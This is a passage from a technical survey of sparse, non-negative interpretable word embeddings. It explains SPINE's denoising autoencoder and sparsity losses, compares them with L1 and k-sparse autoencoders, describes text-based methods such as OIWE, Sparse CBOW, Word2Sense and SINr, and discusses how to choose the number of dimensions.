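where x is the dense vector, z is the code and x̃ is the reconstruction. The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The matrices Wₑ and Wₒ hold the weights, and bₑ and bₒ are constants, called biases, that the network also learns. Each row of Wₒ belongs to one hidden unit and is its atom. The decoder therefore rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of atoms, as in SPOWV, plus the fixed vector bₒ.

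The function f, a capped ReLU, replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For example, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 become 0, 0.4 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues ruled out the sigmoid, another common function with values between 0 and 1, because it never reaches exactly zero. An ordinary ReLU gives exact zeros but has no upper limit, so it is hard to say whether an activation of 3 is strong or weak. One of SPINE's losses also makes sense only for values between 0 and 1.

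### Computing a code instead of searching for it

Sparse coding of 15,000 words with 1,000 dimensions means finding 15 million code values as well as the dictionary. SPINE has 601,300 weights and biases, however many words it codes. After training, it can code a new word in one pass through the encoder, while SPOWV needs another optimisation. Speed was also a main motive for Makhzani and Frey (2013), who wanted to avoid the heavy computation of methods such as K-SVD. The network in their paper, *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, was tested on images and needs only matrix multiplications and sorting.

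The drawback is that each hidden unit computes its activation from the dense vector alone, regardless of how much the other units already reconstruct. This matters when atoms overlap. In the NNSE example with the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (0.80, 0.01) had a weight of zero on the second atom because the first atom already reconstructed almost all of the input. An encoder that used the atoms themselves as its weights would compute activations of 0.80 and 0.488, giving a reconstruction of (1.09, 0.39), which is far from the input.

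Training can correct this because the encoder's weights don't have to match the atoms. With weights of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and a bias of −0.02 on the second unit, the activations become 0.79 and 0. But SPINE's 1,000 units share only 300 inputs, so no set of weights can correct for every overlap at once.

Makhzani and Frey prove that an encoder with the atoms as its weights finds the right active units if the atoms are different enough. If the atoms have length one and the k active units are equally strong, the dot product of any two atoms must be at most 1/(2k) in absolute value. But any set of 1,000 such atoms in 300 dimensions includes a pair whose dot product is at least about 0.048 in absolute value, so the guarantee covers at most 10 active units per word. SPINE's settings allow far more, so only experiments can show how good its codes are.

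Subramanian and colleagues attribute SPINE's success to the expressiveness of a neural network, which they contrast with linear matrix factorisation. This explanation is doubtful because the decoder is linear, and a search with the same atoms could pick any code that the encoder produces, or a better one. The encoder may instead help by restricting the codes. A small change in the dense vector changes the activations only slightly, whereas Templeton warned that sparse coding can give two similar vectors very different codes.

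### Adding noise

During training, SPINE adds normally distributed noise to every number of the input, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for GloVe and 0.2 for word2vec. This makes SPINE a denoising autoencoder, a type of network that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008) to make learned features robust to damaged inputs. As Larochelle explains in his lecture slides *Autoencoders*, the loss compares the reconstruction with the clean input, so copying the noisy input is not enough.

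Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 typically changes the input's dot product with any vector of length one by about 0.4. A unit that responds to a faint pattern would therefore switch on and off almost at random and be useless for reconstruction, so training should favour units that respond to strong patterns and stay at zero otherwise. This may be why Subramanian and colleagues' codes were 6% sparser with noise, at a similar reconstruction error.

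### The three losses

Training minimises the sum

L = RL + λ₁ · ASL + λ₂ · PSL

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of two sparsity losses. For N words with dense vectors xᵢ, the three parts are:

RL = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖²

ASL = Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − ρ*)²

PSL = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₕ zᵢₕ(1 − zᵢₕ)

RL, the reconstruction loss, is the average reconstruction error. ASL, the average sparsity loss, penalizes a hidden unit h only if ρₕ, its average activation over all words, exceeds a target ρ*. PSL, the partial sparsity loss, is zero for activations of exactly 0 or 1 and highest for activations of 0.5.

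ASL is not enough by itself because very different activations can have the same average. The table shows the activations of one hidden unit for four words, with a target of 0.15.

| Activations | Average | ASL | PSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the unit is half active for every word. In the second, it is fully active for two words and inactive for the other two. ASL is the same for both rows, but PSL is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. The third row is the worst case for using ASL alone, because the unit meets the target exactly without being zero for any word. Makhzani and Frey already pointed out this weakness in earlier autoencoders, which penalised only average activations.

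The slope of PSL for one activation z is 1 − 2z, so minimising PSL pushes activations below 0.5 towards 0 and those above 0.5 towards 1, most strongly near the two ends. SPINE needs the cap because, without it, the loss would keep falling as activations grew past 1. For example, an activation of 3 would contribute 3 × (1 − 3) = −6.

### What "k-sparse" means

Subramanian and colleagues call SPINE a variant of the k-sparse autoencoder, by which they mean a network where at most k hidden units are active for any input "with high probability". SPINE has no setting called k. Its target average activation of 0.15 over 1,000 units corresponds to a total activation of 150 per word. If all activations are 0 or 1, about 150 units are active for the average word and the other 85% are zero.

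This is a soft limit. ASL averages over words, so one word can have 400 active units if others have fewer. In addition, 300 units with activations of 0.5 count the same as 150 with activations of 1. Slightly exceeding the target also adds little to the loss, since a unit with an average of 0.20 adds only 0.05², or 0.0025.

Makhzani and Frey's network computes all the hidden values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (0.9, 0.4, 0.35, 0.1, −0.2) become (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). The training loss is the reconstruction error alone, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune. Each training step adjusts only the weights of the selected units.

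A small k can leave many units "dead", because the units that the network selects early keep improving while the others never receive an update and so never get selected. Makhzani and Frey avoided this on handwritten digits by starting with k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Classification was slightly better when they kept somewhat more than k units after training.

The example shows another drawback of the hard limit: 0.35 is almost as large as 0.4 but becomes zero. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, applied the rule to codes for whole sentences and object that it requires the same sparsity for every sentence. They also tried Sparsemax, a function that lets the number of active dimensions vary, but it did not help. They scored dimensions by how similar their ten top sentences were, where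 higher is better. On film dialogue, keeping the 15 largest values scored −1.76, dense codes scored −1.85, and the best Sparsemax version scored −2.01. Sparsemax also forces the values in each code to add up to 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the number of active dimensions vary.

SPINE's control over sparsity may be weak. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, trained SPINE with 4,460 or 8,454 units, depending on the corpus, and found that the sparsity setting had little effect on how sparse the codes were. They chose a model whose codes were 95% zeros after 1,000 passes through the data.

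The form of ASL suggests an explanation. If 95% of activations are zero and none exceeds 1, the average activation is at most 0.05. At least two-thirds of the units must then have averages of 0.15 or less, so their ASL is zero for any target of 0.15 or higher. PSL would be responsible for most of the sparsity in such codes.

The objective can also be lowered by shrinking the activations and lengthening the atoms, which NNSE prevents by limiting the atoms' length. If a unit's activations are divided by 100 and its atom is multiplied by 100, an activation of 0.5 adds only about 0.005 to PSL instead of 0.25. In principle, a network with tiny activations and very long atoms could make both sparsity losses almost zero with few zeros in its codes. Training evidently does not reach this extreme, perhaps because PSL also keeps activations that are already near 1 from shrinking.

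### Settings, tuning and ablations

Subramanian and colleagues took the 17,000 most frequent words in the Leipzig corpus, trained SPINE on 15,000 of them, and used the other 2,000 to choose the settings. For both GloVe and word2vec, a grid search gave 1,000 hidden units, a target average of 0.15, and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1; only the noise differed. Overall, 1,000 hidden units worked better than 500 or 2,000.

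The encoder could produce a code for any word that has a dense vector, but in a test on noun phrases, Subramanian and colleagues instead gave words outside the 17,000 a vector of zeros.

Subramanian and colleagues chose the settings with an automatic measure of topic coherence, which Lau and colleagues had shown to correlate with human judgements. Such measures typically average how strongly each pair of a dimension's top words is associated, for example by PMI. The most coherent settings had a high reconstruction error and did badly on downstream tasks, so they set a maximum for the error and picked the most coherent setting below it. They do not give the maximum, so nobody can repeat the choice exactly, and a different maximum could have led to different settings.

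Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for coherence, which is a better criterion for readable codes than the 353 word pairs that Faruqui and colleagues used for SPOWV. When both methods started from GloVe, people found the intruder in 68% of SPINE's dimensions and 28% of SPOWV's. The comparison is complicated because Subramanian and colleagues did not tune SPOWV for coherence. They ran it with its recommended settings, except that they reduced its codes to 1,000 dimensions.

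Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared SPINE and SPOWV more fairly in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*. They trained both methods on vectors from biomedical articles, with 1,000 dimensions each, and tuned them by the similarity of each dimension's top words. They then measured how well those words matched the dimension's best-fitting medical category. With GloVe vectors, SPINE scored 18.1 and SPOWV 9.9. With skip-gram vectors, SPINE scored 16.7 and SPOWV 12.3. SPINE's advantage is therefore not due only to unequal tuning, although this measure involves no human judges.

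Subramanian and colleagues also tested SPINE without the partial sparsity loss, by setting λ₂ to 0. At a comparable reconstruction error, the full version was 22% sparser with GloVe and 67% sparser with word2vec. They do not say what these percentages refer to. If the share of zeros rose by 67% for word2vec, it was at most 60% without the loss, so at least 40% of the activations were non-zero. The loss clearly matters much more than the noise, which added only 6%.

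SPINE's network starts from random weights, so its results can differ between runs. When Guillot and colleagues trained it ten times with the same settings, its correlations with human similarity ratings hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less. The dimensions may still have differed, as they did between Xia and Zhu's two runs of SPINE, so anyone who publishes an interpretation of the dimensions should also publish the trained codes.

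### The case against a plain L1 penalty

Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing ASL and PSL with the L1 sparsity penalty used in NNSE and SPOWV. To reach similar coherence, they had to make the penalty so strong that the reconstruction error became high. At the same reconstruction error, ASL and PSL gave higher coherence. They report no figures for this comparison.

They explain the result by the fact that PSL pushes activations towards 0 or 1, while L1 pushes them all towards 0. A simple case supports this explanation. Suppose a dictionary has one atom of length one, the input is c times that atom, and we can choose the activation z freely. With a coefficient of 1, the total of error and PSL is

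(c − z)² + z(1 − z) = c² + (1 − 2c)z

This is a straight line in z. If c is above 0.5, the line slopes downwards, so the best activation is 1. If c is below 0.5, the best activation is 0. With an L1 penalty of the same strength, the best activation is c − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative.

| Input (c) | L1: activation | L1: squared error | PSL: activation | PSL: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
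| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.04 |

Both penalties produce zeros for the same inputs, but only L1 shrinks the remaining activations, so here PSL achieves the same sparsity with a lower error. Because z(1 − z) equals z − z², PSL is an L1 penalty minus the sum of the squared activations, and it is almost the same as L1 for activations near zero.

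The table also shows a disadvantage of PSL. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.8 both receive an activation of 1, so the code no longer records which word fits the dimension better. Subramanian and colleagues criticise an earlier type of binary word vector for this reason, but their own loss favours binary values. In practice, SPINE's codes keep some of these differences. Guillot and colleagues compared six words in SPINE and in SINr, a method based on groups of co-occurring words, and found that SPINE's codes looked less binary than SINr's. When they replaced all non-zero values with 1, SPINE's similarity scores fell somewhat, so the differences between activations carry information.

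The other objection to L1 is that it does not depend on how zeros are distributed across dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues imagine binary codes with two dimensions. In one arrangement, the first dimension is zero for all words and the second is one for all words. In the other, the first dimension is zero for half the words, and the second is zero for the rest. L1 is the same for both, although the first dimension is useless in the first arrangement.

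For four words, the first arrangement gives every word the code (0, 1), and the second gives two words (0, 1) and two words (1, 0). L1 adds up to 4 and PSL is zero in both cases. With a target of 0.15, ASL is 0.85² = 0.72 for the first arrangement and 2 × 0.35² = 0.25 for the second, so SPINE's loss is lower for the second entirely because of ASL.

This advantage over L1 is limited, because ASL penalises a unit only when its average is above the target. ASL is zero whether one dimension is active for 10% of words and another for none, or each is active for 5%. Earlier sparse autoencoders also penalised averages below the target, with a penalty that grows without limit as a unit's average approaches zero. SPINE leaves out that half of the penalty, so it loses the protection against dead units.

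The objection also leaves out the reconstruction error, which is part of the full objective. If all four words have the code (0, 1), they get the same reconstruction. Unless their dense vectors are identical, the second arrangement can therefore have a lower error, and training with an L1 penalty would then favor it too. Subramanian and colleagues report similar problems with L1 in their experiments, but again give no figures.

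Later work on language models supports the objection to shrinkage. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty to train autoencoders on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and they believe that shrinkage significantly harmed their results. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the same reason for replacing L1 with Makhzani and Frey's rule, which also gave lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. However, Templeton and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so shrinks strong activations less. Their numerical measures improved, but the features became less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify.

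### Sparse autoencoders for language models

The sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on language models have nearly the same structure as SPINE. The version by Templeton and colleagues has an encoder with a ReLU, a linear decoder, and a loss that combines squared reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Its input is the model's internal activations for a token in context, so "bank" can receive different codes in different sentences, whereas SPINE gives each word one code. It is also much larger, with up to 34 million hidden units, of which fewer than 300 are active for the average token. The loss has no counterpart to ASL or PSL. Its sparsity penalty is an L1 penalty with each activation multiplied by the length of its atom, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening atoms. Many newer versions keep only the k largest activations, a design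 that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace to Makhzani and Frey. Templeton and colleagues write that the modern work builds on papers that applied dictionary learning to neural embeddings, citing SPOWV, SPINE, and the papers by Arora and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. In their view, many of these papers anticipated the current idea of superposition, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, though often in different terms.

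## Learning sparse non-negative vectors directly from text

SPOWV and SPINE recode finished dense vectors, so they need no corpus. However, the sparse codes lack any information the dense vectors lost, and recoding can lose more. Learning sparse vectors directly from text avoids both losses, but it requires a corpus and retraining whenever the settings change.

Recoding dense vectors as sparse ones can greatly reduce their accuracy. In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) trained word2vec's CBOW model on a billion words of Wikipedia, and its dense vectors solved 73.6% of a set of analogies. When they recoded these vectors with SPOWV's software, the score fell to 28.7% with 300 dimensions and 67.4% with 3,000. Sparse vectors that they learned directly from the text scored 70.1% with only 300 dimensions. The 300-dimension result is a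 little unfair to SPOWV, which is meant to be overcomplete. The comparison also gives no evidence of losses in the dense vectors themselves, because these scored highest.

NNSE also learns from text, but its table of co-occurrence counts takes so much memory that Sun and colleagues could fit NNSE only to the 40,000 most frequent words, about a tenth of their vocabulary. Their method, Sparse CBOW, avoids the table by reading the text as a stream. So does OIWE (online interpretable word embeddings), which Luo, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (2015). Word2Sense and SINr count co-occurrences, but they turn the counts into sparse vectors without first compressing them into dense ones.

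| Method | Dimensions | Where the zeros come from | What prevents negative values | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIWE | 300 | replacing negative values with 0 | the same step | dimensions, limits on the learning rate |
| Sparse CBOW | 300 | an L1 penalty | nothing | dimensions, penalty λ |
| Word2Sense | about 2,250 | keeping the 75 largest values | values are probabilities | number of senses, how many to merge, how many values to keep |
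| SINr | 4,460 or 8,454 in two English corpora | missing links between words | values are shares of a total | resolution, which controls the number of dimensions |

### Keeping skip-gram non-negative

In skip-gram, if w is the vector of a word and u is the vector of a real neighbour or a randomly drawn word, the update for u is

u ← u + γ · (y − σ(u · w)) · w

where γ is the learning rate, y is 1 for a real neighbour and 0 for a random word, and σ converts the dot product into a probability between 0 and 1. The update moves u towards w if the two words really occurred together and away from w if they did not. The vector w gets a similar update.

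After each update, Luo and colleagues project the vector onto the nearest non-negative one by replacing every negative number with 0. Unlike the original skip-gram, their version uses the same vector for a word whether it is the centre word or a neighbour.

The objective favours zeros even though it has no sparsity penalty. The dot product of two non-negative vectors can't be below 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model can't give a random pair a probability below 0.5. Training on random pairs therefore keeps lowering u in every dimension where w is active. The best outcome for unrelated words is to share no active dimensions. However, no setting determines how many zeros this produces, and Luo and colleagues do not report the sparsity of their vectors, so anyone who uses the method would need to count the active dimensions to know how sparse the vectors are.

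The zeros also help to fix the axes, because if every value were well above 0, one could rotate all the vectors slightly without making any value negative or changing how well the model fits the text.

Projection has a drawback when the learning rate is too high. Suppose a word has the vector (0.40, 0.05, 0.02, 0.03), and the update direction is (0.5, −1, −0.8, −0.4). The table shows the updated vector at four learning rates, before projection.

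| Learning rate | Updated vector | Values below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.45, −0.05, −0.06, −0.01) | 3 |
| 0.06 | (0.43, −0.01, −0.028, 0.006) | 2 |
| 0.036 | (0.418, 0.014, −0.009, 0.016) | 1 |
| 0.0216 | (0.411, 0.028, 0.003, 0.021) | 0 |

At a rate of 0.1, projection leaves (0.45, 0, 0, 0). The first value increases by the full amount, but the other three stop at zero before decreasing by theirs, so the vector moves in a different direction from the one the model calculated. It also loses three of its four active dimensions in one step, perhaps because of a single random word. Lower rates shrink all the changes together, which mostly preserves the direction.

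Luo and colleagues therefore test the learning rate before each update. They repeatedly multiply it by 0.6 until fewer than one in 60 dimensions (at most four out of 300) would fall from a positive value to a negative one, or until the rate reaches a floor of 0.0000025. People found the intruder in 61% of dimensions with plain projection and in 95% with the adjusted learning rate. Muddled top words may therefore be a sign that the update steps are too large. The adjustment also makes some updates very small, so they contribute less to training.

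The top words of two of the resulting dimensions are "type, form, way, kind, manner" and "Franz, Johann, Wilhelm, Friedrich, von". Another has "translates, describes, combines, included, includes", which seem to be grouped partly by grammar. These vectors come from text8, a small sample of Wikipedia, so it's unclear how well the method works on a large corpus.

### Adding a penalty to CBOW

Sun and colleagues put an L1 penalty on CBOW's word vectors, but not on the separate vectors that represent neighbouring words. They optimise with dual averaging, as in SPOWV.

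The algorithm sets a number in a word's vector to 0 if the size of its average gradient is at most λ/n, where n is how often the word occurs in the corpus. The threshold falls as n rises because the penalty counts each word once, while the prediction part of the objective counts every occurrence. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.05 for a word that occurs 20 times and 0.001 for a word that occurs 1,000 times. A frequent word can therefore keep a nonzero number in a dimension that helps only slightly at each occurrence.

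When the average gradient is larger than the threshold, the published version subtracts the threshold with the sign of the number's previous value, which doesn't work if that value was 0. An implementation should take the sign from the average gradient instead, as SPOWV does.

Sun and colleagues chose λ much as Faruqui and colleagues did, using similarity scores on part of WS-353 and requiring at least 90% of vector entries to be zero. The resulting vectors have about 30 active dimensions per word, compared with about 125 in the 3,000-dimensional SPOWV codes.

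Sparse CBOW allows negative values, but Sun and colleagues show only the words with the highest values in a dimension, such as "poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian, stochastic". These lists are much more coherent than those of ordinary CBOW, but the words with the most negative values could be about something else. NNSE did better than Sparse CBOW on an automatic version of the intrusion test, and Sun and colleagues suggest that non-negativity may be the reason. One could replace negative values with 0 after each step, as SPOWV's non-negative variant does, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

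### Word2Sense: one document per word

Panigrahi and colleagues instead obtain non-negative values by making every code a probability distribution. Their method, Word2Sense, uses latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model usually used to find the topics in a collection of documents. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. To generate a word, the model picks a topic from the document's mixture, then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and mixtures from the words.

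In Word2Sense, each "document" is the collection of words that occur near one particular word, and the topics are called senses. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each of 255,434 words, count the words that occur up to five positions before or after it. The corpus has about 3.5 billion words from Wikipedia and British websites.
2. Fit LDA with 3,000 senses. This gives each word a mixture of senses and each sense a distribution over words.
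3. Calculate a second mixture for each word, based on its appearances in other words' documents, and add it to the first.
4. Merge senses that are nearly the same, which leaves about 2,250, and add up their values.
5. Multiply each value by how common the sense is in the whole corpus.
6. Keep the 75 largest values, set the rest to 0, and divide by the total so that the code adds up to 1.

The second mixture in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a sense accounts for 0.1% of the corpus, "inmate" makes up 2% of the words in that sense, and "inmate" makes up 0.01% of all words. The probability that an occurrence of "inmate" comes from this sense is then 0.02 × 0.001/0.0001, or 20%.

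Step 6 guarantees at least 96.7% zeros. Panigrahi and colleagues chose a limit of 75 non-zero values because the second mixtures had about 100 on average, and merging removes about a quarter of the senses. As with K-SVD, the limit is the same for every word. Panigrahi and colleagues do not explain step 5, which favours common senses over rare ones.

The codes list many senses for some words. These are seven of the senses for "cell", with their rank in the code and some of their top ten words.

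| Rank | Some of the top words | Meaning of "cell" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plasma, cellular, membranes | biological cell |
| 2 | kinase, immune, gene | biological cell |
| 3 | transfusion, renal, liver | biological cell |
| 8 | squares, columns, rows | box in a table |
| 10 | inmate, jail, prisoner | prison cell |
| 12 | lithium, rechargeable, charger | battery |
| 15 | handset, bluetooth, phones | mobile phone |

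All five meanings are there, but the top three senses cover only one of them. Biology has several dimensions because LDA divides the vocabulary by topic, and scientific text has many topics that involve cells. Mobile phones may rank low because of the British websites, since people in Britain rarely call a phone a "cell".

Some dimensions that look like mistakes result from how the text was prepared. The second sense of "bat" has "cigars, smokers, cigarette" among its top words, probably because the corpus is in lower case, so BAT (British American Tobacco) looks the same as the animal's name.

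### Duplicate senses

Without step 4, Word2Sense would have many dimensions with nearly the same meaning. These duplicates waste space and can make similar words look different. Suppose LDA finds two clothing senses, and "shirt" has values of 0.9 and 0.1 on them while "jacket" has 0.1 and 0.9. The cosine similarity of the two codes is only 0.22. After merging, both words have a value of 1 on a single clothing dimension, and their similarity is 1.

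To find duplicate senses, Panigrahi and colleagues compare the word distributions of every pair using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They repeatedly merge the two closest groups of senses, where the distance between two groups is the average square root of this divergence over all pairs of senses. The user decides how many senses remain. Removing a quarter of the senses improved the results.

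They show four randomly chosen groups of merged senses:

| Senses merged | Some top words of three of these senses |
|---|---|
| 6 | tennessee, kentucky, alabama / idaho, oregon, montana / illinois, chicago, wisconsin |
| 19 | lol, im, thats / dont, ive, cant / my, ve, have |
| 5 | adventure, gameplay, 3d / multiplayer, xbox, shooter / cheats, mario, nintendo |
| 7 | striker, midfield, defender / swansea, derby, leicester / manager, albion, club |

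Common words can dominate dimensions, as the largest group shows. It consists of 19 of LDA's 3,000 senses, all for the informal language of blogs and chat, which has no particular subject. Merging reduces these to one dimension but doesn't make it more meaningful. Common words also appear in otherwise coherent senses, since a sense's top words are those with the highest probability. For example, "the" is among the top ten words of the sense about tables.

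Merging also removes real distinctions. The first group covers different regions of the United States, so merging puts Memphis and Idaho on the same dimension. Whether that is a loss depends on the use. *SCDTour* (2025), a method for detecting changes in word meaning, also places similar dimensions next to each other and merges them. It detected changes about as well with the merged dimensions as with the full set, or better.

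### Narrowing the senses by context

A word usually has only one of its senses in a sentence. Word2Sense can adjust a word's code to its context by looking for a mixture of senses that makes the surrounding words likely. It starts from the word's code as it was before merging, with 100 values instead of 75. Each step multiplies every value by a factor that is larger for senses that fit the context better, then rescales the values to add up to 1.

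Suppose "cell" has the values 0.6 for biology, 0.3 for prison, 0.1 for phones and 0 for football, and the context is about a prisoner. If one step multiplies only the prison value by 4, the values become 0.6, 1.2, 0.1 and 0. Dividing by their total of 1.9 gives 0.32, 0.63, 0.05 and 0.

The football value stays at 0 because 0 times anything is 0. The context can therefore narrow down the word's senses but can't add new ones. This is useful if a sentence about a prisoner's phone also mentions football, but it also prevents the method from recovering a sense missing from the original code.

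In a short context, a few misleading words could push the code towards the wrong sense, so Panigrahi and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting values. They tuned the strength of this penalty separately for each task. Word2Sense predicted human ratings of word similarity in context slightly better with the adjusted codes than with the original ones.

### SINr: communities in a graph of words

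SINr (Sparse Interpretable Node Representations) has no vectors to train. Prouteau, Connes and colleagues introduced it in *SINr* (2021) as a method for any kind of graph, meaning a set of nodes with links between them. For text, the nodes are words, and each link has a weight that records how often two words occur close together. SINr divides the graph into communities, groups of words with many links among themselves. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's value on it is the share of the word's links that lead to that community:

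value of word u for community C = (weight of u's links to words in C) / (weight of all u's links)

*From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) illustrates this with a graph of eight nodes and 12 links. Suppose the nodes are words and every link has weight 1. "Basil", "thyme", "garlic" and "mint" are all linked to one another, which makes six links. "Gold" and "silver" are linked to each other and to "coin" and "jewellery", which makes five. The last link connects "mint" and "coin".

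To find communities, SINr uses the Louvain method, which looks for a division with high modularity:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − γ · (d_c/2m)² ]

Here m is the total number of links, L_c is the number of links inside community c, and d_c is the sum of the link counts of the words in c. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community, and the second is roughly the share expected by chance. The resolution γ is usually 1.

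If the herbs and garlic form one community and the other four words form another, the values of d_c are 13 and 11. The modularity is 6/12 − (13/24)² + 5/12 − (11/24)², or 0.41. Moving "mint" to the second community would lower it to 0.22, and putting all eight words in one community would give 0. The Louvain method starts with each word in its own community and moves words to neighbouring communities as long as this raises the modularity. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process.

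With the first division, the codes are:

| Word | Links | Cooking | Metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| basil, thyme, garlic | 3 each | 1 | 0 |
| mint | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| coin | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| gold, silver | 3 each | 0 | 1 |
| jewellery | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The code for "mint" records both of its senses, although the word belongs to only one community. A disadvantage of this design is that "coin" gets a value of 0.33 for cooking solely through its link with "mint", which the Louvain method had to assign to a single community. In a real graph, "coin" would have many more links, so one ambiguous neighbour would matter less.

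To make a word's code, SINr in effect takes the word's row of the co-occurrence table, adds up the entries in each community's columns, and divides each sum by the row total. Contexts such as "car" and "automobile" then count as one if they are in the same community, which deals with the problem that Murphy and colleagues saw in raw PPMI rows.

### Settings and failures of SINr

The values can't be negative because they are shares, and they are zero wherever a word has no links to a community. But a single link makes a dimension active, so frequent words can have many active dimensions. SINr limits this by leaving out words with fewer than three letters, such as "of", and by removing links between words that occur together less often than expected by chance. Nothing guarantees a particular level of sparsity, so the example in the SINr software documentation also keeps only the 100 largest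 values of each code.

The 2021 paper describes SINr as parameter-free, but the later version lets the user set the resolution γ. Higher values produce more and smaller communities. In the small graph above, for example, at γ = 3 the two communities would have a modularity of −0.59, lower than the −0.39 for eight single-word communities. With γ = 50, Guillot and colleagues obtained 4,460 dimensions for a vocabulary of 20,814 words and 8,454 dimensions for 58,687 words, an average of five to seven words per community.

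With so many small communities, some dimensions are bound to be similar, and SINr has no step for merging them. In one of Prouteau and colleagues' models, the 50 nearest neighbours of "mint" all have values on two cooking dimensions, one with the top words "tbsp, oregano, diced, dijon" and the other with "rind, juice, lemon, cayenne". If γ is too low, the Louvain method can miss small communities or join barely related words. Prouteau and colleagues' French model has a dimension with the top words "network", "channel" and "group", which could be about television but is rather vague.

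The sizes of the communities also vary widely. A few dimensions are active for much of the vocabulary, while many are active for only a few words. A later variant of SINr removes dimensions at both extremes. This leaves about a fifth of the dimensions and improves the similarity scores.

The top words of a dimension tend to be rare, because a word with few links can easily have all of them in one community. In the small graph, "jewellery" has only two links but a value of 1, while "mint" has four links and a highest value of 0.75. This may be why the lists for real words include "hypertriglyceridaemia" (for "insulin") and the guitar brand "charvel" (for "mint"). The guitar dimension makes sense because the British National Corpus contains advertisements for guitars in mint condition. The other two top dimensions for "mint" are about cooking and making coins.

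SINr needs little computation. On the British National Corpus, it took 571 seconds of processor time, including the counting, compared with 1,805 for word2vec and about 130,000 for SPINE. Prouteau and colleagues ran SPINE for 4,000 passes through the data, though 1,000 might have been enough. They also tried learning the values by gradient descent instead of calculating shares, but this was too slow for large graphs.

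The results are also fairly stable, since the only random element is the order in which the Louvain method visits the words. Across ten runs on the same corpus, the communities had an average agreement of 0.96, where 1 means identical. A word's nearest neighbours changed less between runs than with word2vec. With SPINE, usually more than 80% of the neighbours changed, partly because its word2vec input changed too.

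Stable dimensions would help researchers study how meanings change over time, because differences between two periods would be less likely to come from the training. Studying such changes is one of the aims of the project behind SINr, which runs from 2022 to 2026 according to *Dynamic and Interpretable Graph-based word embeddINGs (DIGING)* by LIUM, the computer science laboratory of Le Mans University. As of 2024, however, SINr could not yet handle graphs that change over time. In *Word-Centered Semantic Graphs for Interpretable Diachronic Sense Tracking*, Kolli, Lange and colleagues (2026) build a separate graph for each period around each word they study. They group the surrounding words into communities and match these across periods by the words they share. This method follows the senses of one word through decades of the *New York Times Magazine*, but it does not produce a common set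 of dimensions for the whole vocabulary.

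## Choosing how many dimensions to have and how many to leave active

Most of these methods require the user to choose two numbers, either directly or through a penalty. One is the number of dimensions in the codes, and the other is the number active for a typical word. The two depend on each other, because there are two ways to count the active values in a vocabulary:

active dimensions per word × number of words = active words per dimension × number of dimensions

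NNSE with 1,000 dimensions has about 1.8 million active entries, whether counted by word (51.1 dimensions × 35,560 words) or by dimension (1,818 words × 1,000 dimensions). If a method adds dimensions but keeps the same number active per word, each dimension covers fewer words. Studies that vary the number of dimensions rarely hold the number active per word constant. NNSE's penalty stayed at 0.05 as the number of dimensions grew, and the average word went from 9 active dimensions to 51, so its results mix the effect of having more dimensions with the effect of having more of them active.

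### Varying the number of dimensions

Murphy and colleagues compared NNSE with SVD at different numbers of dimensions on five tests: two on sorting nouns into categories, two on similarity ratings and one on picking synonyms. SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions and got worse on some tests beyond that. NNSE did far worse than SVD when both had few dimensions, but it kept improving and reached about the same level at 1,000. This makes sense because SVD uses every dimension for every word, while NNSE uses only a few for each word and so needs more of them to cover the whole vocabulary.

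Surplus dimensions do not always harm SVD. When Murphy and colleagues used the vectors to predict brain activity, SVD's results did not get worse with more dimensions. They fitted a regression for this test, and a regression can give a noisy dimension a small weight, whereas cosine similarity does not learn weights.

NNSE's dimensions were most readable at a smaller size than the one that gave the best accuracy. These are the intrusion precisions, where guessing would give 17%:

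| Dimensions | NNSE | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 28% |
| 300 | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 44% |

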